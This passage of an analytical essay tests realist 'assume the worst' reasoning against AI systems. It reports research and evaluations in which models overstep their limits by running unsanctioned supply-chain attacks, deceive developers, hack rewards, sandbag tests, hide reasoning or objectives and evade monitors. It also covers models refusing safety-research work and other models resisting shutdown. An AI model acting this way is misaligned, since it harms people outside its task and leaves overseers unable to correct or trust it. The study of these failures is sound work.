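People who apply the rule to AI may mean that a system *may be* hostile, which is what *AI Integrity* and CNAS claim about misaligned systems. FAS reports this as one camp's view and takes it seriously without endorsing it. Some researchers plan safeguards as though a model were hostile, which they can do without believing that it is. A planner who says "may be" should still give a rough probability, because the phrase could mean one chance in ten or one in ten million.

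Or they may mean that a developer *must show* that a system is safe. This rule assigns the burden of proof and doesn't require any suspicion of the system. A city can require an engineer to prove that a bridge will stand, even though a bridge has no intentions. The essayist comes close to this position by asking for enough investment in testing to verify the safety of systems that reach defined levels of capability.

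A developer can meet such a burden in more than one way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses tests of dangerous capabilities mainly to argue that a model is not capable enough to make serious misuse plausible, and so needs no special safeguards. Company policies often work this way. Once a model has the dangerous capability, though, the developer has to argue from its disposition or from the safeguards around it. If current tests cannot rule out a harmful behaviour, a rule that demanded proof of good disposition would amount to a ban, whether or not its author wanted one.

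Demanding proof of safety from an AI developer is easier to defend than demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, if the developer's failure to provide it only delays a product. Iraq's failure to satisfy the analysts helped bring about an invasion.

Despite its title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes none of the three claims. It calls on American officials to prepare for political crises that rapid progress in AI might cause, such as sudden shifts in the balance of power, whether or not any AI system ever turns on its makers.

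### When the threat is a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the different claim in 2025 that a state may treat a rival's AI project as a threat. Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. They were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at intellectual work. Their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each great power would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

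TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States should warn that it will retaliate against any destabilising rival AI project. To make the threat believable, it should also expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes.

Here the adversary is a state, so the realist argument applies without having to be extended to machines. It applies even if AI systems are perfectly obedient, and an obedient superintelligence might frighten a rival's neighbours more than a disobedient one would. The proposal also covers a rival that means well but loses control of its system, much as Crowe's advice covered a Germany with no grand design.

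The proposal is also a triggering rule in nearly its most extreme form. A state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to act before anyone has it, based on an estimate of what a secret project might later achieve. The small country by the river would at least wait until its neighbour had built some bridging equipment. FAS warns that outsiders find AI capabilities hard to check, and that governments and companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide them. It also warns that worst-case assumptions in a crisis could drive escalation even when the feared capability is unreliable or overstated.

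*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the proposal, assesses the dangers differently and seeks an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other over AI. A person can favour that alternative and still believe that the AI systems themselves may be hostile. Two governments that both feared losing control of their own AI would share an interest in preventing that loss, which they would lack if each feared only the other's success.

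## How does a trained AI system differ from a rival state?

Realists developed their argument for states, which have no authority above them, cannot see or predict one another's intentions, and may not survive a misjudgement. They also assumed that a state's strength is easier to measure than its plans, that its neighbours cannot simply take its weapons away, and that it has interests of its own. An AI system differs from a state on nearly all of these points, and some of the differences strengthen the case for the capabilities rule.

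### Who shapes the disposition

A state has no say in how a rival educates its generals, but an AI developer chooses the text a model learns from and the behaviour that training rewards, and can retrain the model if the result is bad. The developer therefore starts with some idea of the model's disposition, which weakens the premise that intentions are hidden.

But training rewards whatever the developer measures, which may not be what the developer wants. CNAS describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects while human judges watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

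Training can also change much more than the developer intended. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, think that a model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it reads, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who adds security holes to code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so they think training on such code shifts the assistant towards a malicious character. When researchers changed the same examples so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider change did not appear.

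The insecure-code experiments are the best evidence against trusting a model because its developer meant well. A developer who had trained a model on faulty code without knowing about these experiments would have badly misjudged its disposition. Developers who know about them can prevent the effect, so they have real and perhaps growing influence over a model's disposition, though they are still far from being able to specify it.

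### What outsiders and insiders can see

Satellites can photograph missile launchers, while a government's plans stay in a few people's heads. With AI it is nearly the other way round.

An army is unlikely to be badly wrong about how many tanks it has, but people testing a model can miss an ability because they asked in the wrong way. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested a model that solved 18% of a set of arithmetic problems. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems, the same model solved 79%.

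So the premise that capability is easier to measure than intention is much weaker for AI. Even for states, it was never as strong as some planners believed, partly because states hide their strength. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center based on Rosato's article, every state hides both its strength and its plans until it is time to use them, as Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s, recommended.

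A developer can inspect its own AI system far more closely than intelligence services have ever been able to inspect a foreign cabinet. It has every number in the model and can record every word the model produces, often including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. CNAS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes gave users answers that its written reasoning contradicted, such as false claims to have carried out actions. Researchers can also find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as secrecy or flattery. In work that Marks and colleagues cite, artificially adding such a pattern made the assistant show the trait.

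The best reply is that developers can have all the numbers that make up a model without understanding them. A model may contain trillions, and CNAS considers it prohibitively difficult to predict from them how a large system will react across varied situations. The model's written reasoning is easier to follow, but developers can make it unreliable as evidence. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

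Outsiders usually have neither the numbers nor the transcripts. FAS notes that when a state promises that a human approves its military AI's decisions, other states can hardly check, and even some of the state's own decision-makers may not know how people use the system in practice. A government assessing a rival's AI can't see its capability or its disposition, whereas American analysts in 1961 could at least photograph Soviet launch sites.

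### What changes faster

A state's intentions can change faster than its army, but the numbers in a trained model stay the same until somebody changes them, and so does its disposition (how it tends to behave in each kind of circumstance). But its capability can grow quickly. An operator can connect the same model to a web browser or a team of other agents in an afternoon, and the developer may release a stronger successor within months.

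The realists' best premise, that a state's intentions can change, is weaker when applied to an AI model with fixed weights. A small country has to worry that a friendly neighbour will elect a hostile government next year, but a fixed model will not change in that way.

A fixed disposition can still produce new behaviour in new circumstances. The agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of the obstacle course did not change when the coin moved, but its behaviour was now wrong. Giving a model new tools also changes its circumstances. A successor is a different system and may have a different disposition. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models but unusually prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Later models from both companies were even more capable and misbehaved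 less. A model's good record is therefore weak evidence about the version that replaces it.

Fast-growing capability is also a reason to prepare early, even if no one's intentions change. A hospital may have to strengthen its network early because attackers' AI tools might improve before it can replace its old software. But the hospital then has to forecast what those tools will be able to do in a year or two, and such forecasts can be badly wrong, as the forecasts of Soviet missiles were.

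### What people allow the system to do

Much of what an AI system can do depends on what people have connected it to, whereas the large neighbour needs nobody's permission to use its bridging equipment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a guide for organisations that use AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has access to. By this definition, a model that can write excellent hacking software but cannot run it or reach the internet lacks the capability to break into a network. Abbot Smith made the same distinction between a country's resources and the courses of action within its power.

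Limiting access can be a cheap and effective precaution. A company can let an agent draft letters but not send them, or read the accounts but not make payments. Such limits prevent a large share of the loss (r in the threshold p × r × L > C), and their cost (C) is the value of the work the agent could have done with wider access.

That value grows as systems improve, and so does the pressure to relax the limits. The officials who set the limits may have strong reasons to lift them. CNAS notes that a model for intelligence analysis is more useful when it can see more data, and that one for cyber operations would be most effective with direct access to the open internet. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Defense Department accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

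The limits also depend on software, and a model that is good at breaking into networks may also be able to escape from one. An assessor of such a model should treat the limits as part of the opposition that determines its net capability, and ask whether the model could defeat them.

### Who can stop it

In Mearsheimer's "911 problem", a state in trouble has nobody to call. Nor can it recall a rival's army. A hospital whose AI system misbehaves can call the developer, who can restrict the model, retrain it or switch it off. Governments can order the developer to act and prosecute people who misuse the system. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The withdrawal came in April 2025, within days of the update's release.

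The premise that no authority stands above the actor is false for most AI systems in ordinary use. The premise that one mistake may be fatal is also weaker if someone notices the mistake in time to correct it.

The strongest objection is that a developer can switch off only the copies it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. The developer would also be unable to switch off a model that copied itself to outside computers.

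The people in charge may also be reluctant to act. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. An army that had built its planning around a model would probably be even more reluctant to give it up. Developers and governments may also disagree about what to do. CNAS attributes the confrontation between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026 partly to different views about how to handle reliability and alignment in military use. And a state that fears a rival's military AI still has no authority above governments to appeal to.

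### Many identical copies

Researchers can put the same AI model in the same situation as often as they like and measure how frequently it misbehaves. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases. Nobody has ever had comparable evidence about a government's intentions, because historians cannot rerun a crisis such as July 1914 to see how often Germany goes to war.

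However, the result applies only to situations like those tested. Even a low failure rate can also produce many failures when a system is widely used. At a million uses a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day.

Identical systems may also fail together. Suppose ten different guards each miss one intruder in ten, and their mistakes are independent. All ten will miss the same intruder only one time in ten billion. If the guards are ten copies of one model looking at the same picture, whatever fools one will probably fool the rest, and the chance that they all miss the intruder may be close to one in ten.

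Combining a model's repeated answers to the same question cancels random mistakes but leaves the mistakes that every copy makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the errors that remained after combining answers were more consistent. An attacker who finds one of these shared mistakes can exploit it at every bank that uses the model.

### Do models have stable aims?

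Realists can safely assume that states at least want to survive. Their argument depends on a premise like this, because a state that wanted nothing would have no reason to attack. Researchers disagree about whether AI models have stable aims of any kind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models as such have no autonomous goals. Even if this is right, a company can build an agent around a language model and give the agent a goal.

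Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices fitted a consistent ranking, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C would generally prefer A to C.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that it is easy to fit a ranking to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should also carry over to new ones. To take an invented example, a model that prefers a new clinic to a new park should also prefer a new hospital to the park. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Each model then chose between every version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. That gave 3,000 series of seven results for each model, and a series passed if the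 model chose each version at least as often as every less attractive one.

| Size of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, and it depended more on whether the model could reason before answering. The test is strict, since a model that chose one version in 10 of 20 trials and the next version in 9 would fail the whole series. A model with fairly stable values could therefore do badly. But even the best model failed about a quarter of the series, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have a settled ranking of outcomes.

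An AI system's values are hard to measure partly because, as Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Singapore Consensus*, simple choices in test design can produce very different results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which gave models large social surveys, reports that the apparent swings in their answers come from three interacting factors rather than random noise. If so, answers that look unstable may still come from a stable set of preferences.

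#### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele and colleagues approached the dispute by studying models' errors. A model with a stable wrong aim should go wrong in the same direction every time, while a model without one should go wrong in all directions. They split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the target is 0 and a model answers 10 every time, its squared error is 100 and all of it comes from bias. If it answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half, its squared error is still 100, but its average answer is 0, so all of the error comes from variance.

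Hägele and colleagues gave several 2025 models science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be more random. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

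This is useful evidence against the idea of AI as a patient enemy, but it concerns shares of error, which can mislead. Suppose a better model has 10 units of consistent error instead of 50, and 30 units of random error instead of 50. The random share rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. A consistent wrong aim that appeared in only one job in 10,000 would also hardly affect the averages, even if it did more harm than all the other errors together.

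The finding also seems to conflict with that of Ajayi and colleagues, whose models became more coherent when they reasoned. But Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger allowance for reasoning made errors somewhat less random. Errors were most random when a model happened to reason for an unusually long time, which often means the question is hard.

#### Where would the aims be?

If the assistant is a character that the model generates, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the character may have aims even if the model has none. In one test, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that training gave it this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model was probably filling in what a villainous AI would say. Even an explicit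 statement of a hostile aim may therefore be weak evidence that the system has one.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary describes two opposing views of what lies behind the assistant character. In one, the model has its own agency and uses the character as a mask. In the other, the model runs the character the way an operating system runs a program, without wanting anything itself. The summary leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

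If models have no stable aims, a rule designed for scheming adversaries fits them badly. But their past good behaviour would then be a poor guide to the future, which is a reason to limit what they can do. If they do have stable aims, researchers have more to gain from studying their dispositions, unless the models conceal them. In either case, an agent could do serious damage by pursuing a wrong aim for just a single three-hour job.

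Researchers who assess the risk of losing control of AI have begun to examine dispositions and capabilities separately. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Motive is whether a system might attempt harm, which does not require a lasting aim, and opportunity is whether the attempt could succeed against the safeguards. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' own agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

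Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models separately for misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. In simulated scenarios, differences in capability alone did not explain why some models did undetected harm more often than others. The researchers built the scenarios from the same ingredients as the scores, so agreement between the scores and the results is weaker evidence than agreement with incidents in ordinary use would be. Still, a strict version of the capabilities rule would have been a poor way to rank these models by threat.

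### Millions of users

A state's leaders may disagree, but the state usually has one foreign policy. A single AI model may serve millions of people who want different things. If a model has ten million users and one in 100,000 is hostile, it has 100 hostile users. Even if only one person in ten million is hostile, the chance that the model has at least one hostile user is about 63%.

This makes the capabilities rule stronger for misuse than for states. The small country has to estimate whether its one neighbour is hostile, while the developer of a very popular model can be almost certain that some of its users are hostile without knowing anything about any particular person. FAS adds that AI tools have made an actor's capabilities less dependent on the usual signs of strength, so a planner who watches only large, well-funded groups may miss the attacker.

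The best reply is that restricting everyone mostly burdens innocent people. If 100 users in ten million are hostile, there are 99,999 innocent users for each hostile one. Most of the 100 will lack the skill, materials or patience to do grave harm, and some will switch to another company's model if this one refuses them. A developer can sometimes do better by using evidence of intention, for example by giving a verified hospital security team abilities that it withholds from anonymous accounts. Restrictions on everyone are easiest to defend when one successful attack would be catastrophic and few innocent people need the ability.

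The table shows how far each premise holds for states and for the two kinds of AI danger that involve something like an intention. In misuse the actor is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system.

| Premise | States | AI misuse | AI misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority can restrain the actor | Holds | Mostly fails, but holds for governments and for criminals beyond the reach of the law | Fails while the developer controls every copy; may hold once a copy is out of reach |
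| The actor's aims are hidden | Mostly holds | Holds for most users | Holds in part for developers, who can inspect and retest the model; mostly holds for outsiders |
| Aims can change before defences are ready | Holds | Holds for individuals, but matters little when some users are always hostile | Weak for a fixed model; stronger for its successors |
| Capability is easier to measure than aims | Often holds, with famous exceptions | Holds in part: tests can measure the model's help but not the user's own skill | Doubtful, since testers can miss abilities as well as dispositions |
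| Others cannot cheaply reduce the actor's capability | Mostly holds | Fails while the developer controls access; holds for published or stolen models | Fails while limits on access work; stronger as people relax them |
| One mistake may be fatal | Holds for some wars | Holds only for the gravest misuse | Holds only where nobody could reverse the harm |
| The actor has interests of its own | Holds | Holds | Disputed |

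## Can tests show what an AI system is disposed to do?

Realists tell states to plan on capability because they think nobody can know a rival's intentions. An AI developer is better placed than a foreign ministry because it can watch its model in staged situations, search it for a hidden objective, or study its written reasoning and internal activity. As with the depot inspections, whether a good result justifies relaxing a precaution depends on how often a dangerous system would pass.

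### Staged scenarios

In a staged scenario, researchers create a situation in which a model could misbehave and count how often it does. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in simulations of this kind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will later install.

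According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2%. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these rates are for a more dangerous system than the one customers get.

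The rates are good evidence of a disposition but much weaker evidence of hostile intention. Astra's behaviour looks more like overeagerness than covert hostility. It often asked for permission before attacking, which an agent with a secret plan would be unlikely to do. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

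The difference might not matter to the victims of an attack, but it affects the remedy. An overeager contractor may only need clearer instructions. AISI tried instructions stating that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

The rates also mix disposition with capability, because AISI counted completed attacks and completing one takes skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told models to break into a well-defended simulated network. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Suppose Astra and Sol were equally inclined to attack and each tried in 30% of the September runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded one time in five. Their rates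 would then be close to the ones AISI found. Skill may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since posting a comment from a fake account takes very little skill.

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. In realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out less flattering independent findings, which appeared only in the longer technical document released with it. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave well in one kind of task and badly in another, just as a state may honour every trade treaty and break every fishing agreement. A single score for trustworthiness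 would hide that difference.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used a staged test to check whether four frontier models, working as coding assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the work, so the researchers do not know what those models would have done if they had accepted.

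#### Replaying an attack

Researchers can learn more by returning to a single episode and changing one thing at a time. In the summer of 2026, during an AISI exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI and Anthropic later restarted the model from partway through the episode.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The reruns began at a point chosen from a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack in a fresh exercise. But the other models faced similar conditions, so the setting alone does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often.

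AISI edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it said yes and went ahead anyway. A model's answers about its conduct may therefore be no better a guide to what it will do than the large neighbour's promise of peace.

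The model also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never made the opposite mistake. In the terms Hägele and colleagues used for AI errors, this looks like bias rather than variance. Bias would be more worrying than random confusion, but a strong tendency to finish the task would produce the same pattern without any lasting wish to harm anyone.

### The case against staged tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The apes seemed to do remarkably well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers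 had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

The twelve authors all worked at AISI, so this criticism came from inside the field. They argued that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models in the language of human motives. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would agree. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, when the model may simply have played badly. But Summerfield and colleagues accepted that study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

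In their most useful example, researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A but also let it learn that dessert B is better, and the model wavers. Nobody would be alarmed by this, but a model ordered both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict. If it sometimes keeps working, the result sounds like resistance to shutdown. A good control would test whether the model wavers just as much when the scenario is harmless.

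They also discuss the objection that propensity doesn't matter because a model able to scheme is dangerous anyway, which is the strict form of the capabilities rule. They reply that a capable model without the propensity poses a risk of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is a good answer about misalignment but not about misuse, since a criminal can also tell a compliant model what to do.

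Another objection is that the stakes are high enough to justify treating any kind of data as evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not affect how researchers read the evidence for it. The reasoning behind precautions supports their answer, because high stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worth taking but do not make the harm more likely.

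Defenders of staged tests can argue, as CNAS did, that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure. They can also now cite better experiments. AISI's study of Astra gives rates, compares three models and varies the instructions. The reruns of Mythos 5 measure the effect of changing a single fact. Some evidence now comes from tests meant to measure skill rather than from scenarios written to tempt a model. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

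The criticism of language is still partly valid. AISI describes Mythos 5's one-sided errors as "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, but the pattern of errors would be just as important if it had a more neutral name.

### Audits for a planted objective

Staged scenarios reveal only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to test for. In an audit, investigators have to work out for themselves what is wrong with a model. To check whether audits work, one team can train a model to have a particular objective and challenge other teams to discover it.

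Samuel Marks led the best-known experiment of this kind at Anthropic, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. AI training often uses an automatic scoring system in place of human judgement, and such systems have flaws. The researchers gave a Claude model documents describing invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the system.

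Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine the numbers inside the model and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Customers and foreign governments usually have access more like the fourth team's.

In December 2025, AISI published less encouraging results from an audit game that tested ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions. The other team could not reliably tell which ones had been trained this way. This failure also makes capability tests less trustworthy, because a sandbagging model would look weaker than it is.

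Planting an objective in a model lets researchers check the auditors' answers, but it also makes the exercise unlike real life. The Anthropic model had one definite objective, and its training data contained documents about it. A model that goes wrong by accident may have only a loose collection of unwanted behaviors, with no training documents describing them.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

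A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so reading it for signs of bad intentions may miss some. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the researchers presumed it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

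Leaving out a hint is not necessarily deceptive. Summerfield and colleagues' objection to this line of research is that nobody knows how often a model should be expected to mention a hint. People also leave out much of what influences them when they explain a decision. Still, the study shows that reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive someone, that is a good reason to investigate, though the model may be playing a role, as Claude Opus 4 probably was when it wrote about paperclips.

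Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI stresses the importance of developing audit techniques that go beyond examining that reasoning.

One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A linear probe calculates a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. The researchers set the weights using examples of honest and dishonest answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probe on new situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. At a score threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

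This result is impressive, but the probe would be hard to use on a large scale. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The researchers considered its performance too weak for a robust defence against deception. Detecting a deceptive response is also different from detecting a lasting aim, and a probe trained on acted lies might miss other kinds of lie.

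### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results, because signs that the environment was simulated may have affected what the model did. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might attack more freely because it treats the test as a game.

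Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Models are good at this, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. It is more useful to ask whether a model behaves differently when there are signs of a test.

Making the tests more realistic helps. For its 2025 tests of Claude models, AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company. The models considered whether they were being tested much less often than they did in the standard version of the software on which AISI had built the simulation. AISI also ran the simulation with summaries of tasks from its own staff's use of Claude, so that if a model still suspected a test, the researchers could see whether the task or the surroundings had caused the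 suspicion.

In the reruns of Mythos 5, clear evidence that the target was a real person didn't stop the model's attacks, as it should have if they had been a harmless game. The model often still reasoned that the target was simulated, so the reruns can't show what it would do if it fully accepted that someone was real. But a tendency to dismiss such evidence is itself dangerous. According to Anthropic, in four earlier incidents its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that behaves badly only in tests can still do harm if the test is not properly isolated.

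### A combined score for loss of control

Researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere tried in November 2026 to combine many tests of this kind into one forecast. Huang and colleagues, whose separate scores for motive, capability and evasion came up in the comparison with states, divided the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception. They measured these with 29 tasks and multiplied the results:

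Loss-of-control score = Misaligned motive × Harmful capability × Monitoring evasion

This is close to Singer's formula with a third factor added. To check it, the researchers wrote 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios, for a total of 400 test cases. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful action and GPT-4.1, an older model, detected nothing wrong when it reviewed the record.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the score accounted for about 71% of the variation. For individual pairs of models and scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the score accounted for about 32%. The score was therefore fairly good at ranking models but much worse at predicting where a particular model would go wrong. With only 13 models, the 0.84 is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from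 about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent cases.

A more serious problem is that in some of the published examples, the instructions supplied the harmful aim. One instruction was to keep an unauthorised hidden copy of malicious code. A model that obeys shows that it will follow a bad instruction, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. Summerfield and colleagues would ask how the model behaves without the instruction.

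The framework is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the researchers traced the difference to evasion of monitoring. Training and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses reduced its failures while preserving its general performance. It is unknown whether the score predicts loss of control outside simulations.

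### What is a pass worth?

In the river example, an inspection could lower the chance of hostility from 5% to below 1% only if fewer than 19% of hostile neighbours would pass. Nobody knows what share of dangerous AI models would pass a test, because measuring it would require many models already known to be dangerous. The nearest substitute is to test models with planted objectives. All three Anthropic teams with full access found the planted objective, but they examined the same model. Even three independent audits with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 63%, and these three provide less evidence than that.

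A failure can be much more informative than a pass if safe models rarely fail the same way. A company choosing a model for unsupervised security work has good reason to avoid Mythos 5 if one of the three models that attacked in 13% of reruns or fewer can do the job. But a pass on any of these tests would not justify giving a model with Mythos 5's hacking skill unrestricted internet access. Limits on access are usually a small burden, and the tests cannot yet show that harm is unlikely enough to do without them.

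## Could treating AI systems as hostile make them more dangerous?

Mines that work as designed can still leave the small country worse off if they frighten its neighbour into attacking. Precautions against AI might backfire similarly. A system with aims of its own might respond to being treated as an enemy, and a system without its own aims might still learn from human writing that AI is supposed to be an enemy.

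### How defence provokes

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem between states. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours, but many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Sir Edward Grey, who received Crowe's memorandum, thought Germany faced no danger comparable to Britain's, since no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

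Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that everyone can see they are peaceful. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. This reasoning treats a rival's complaint as proof of guilt, so a government that follows it cannot tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one.

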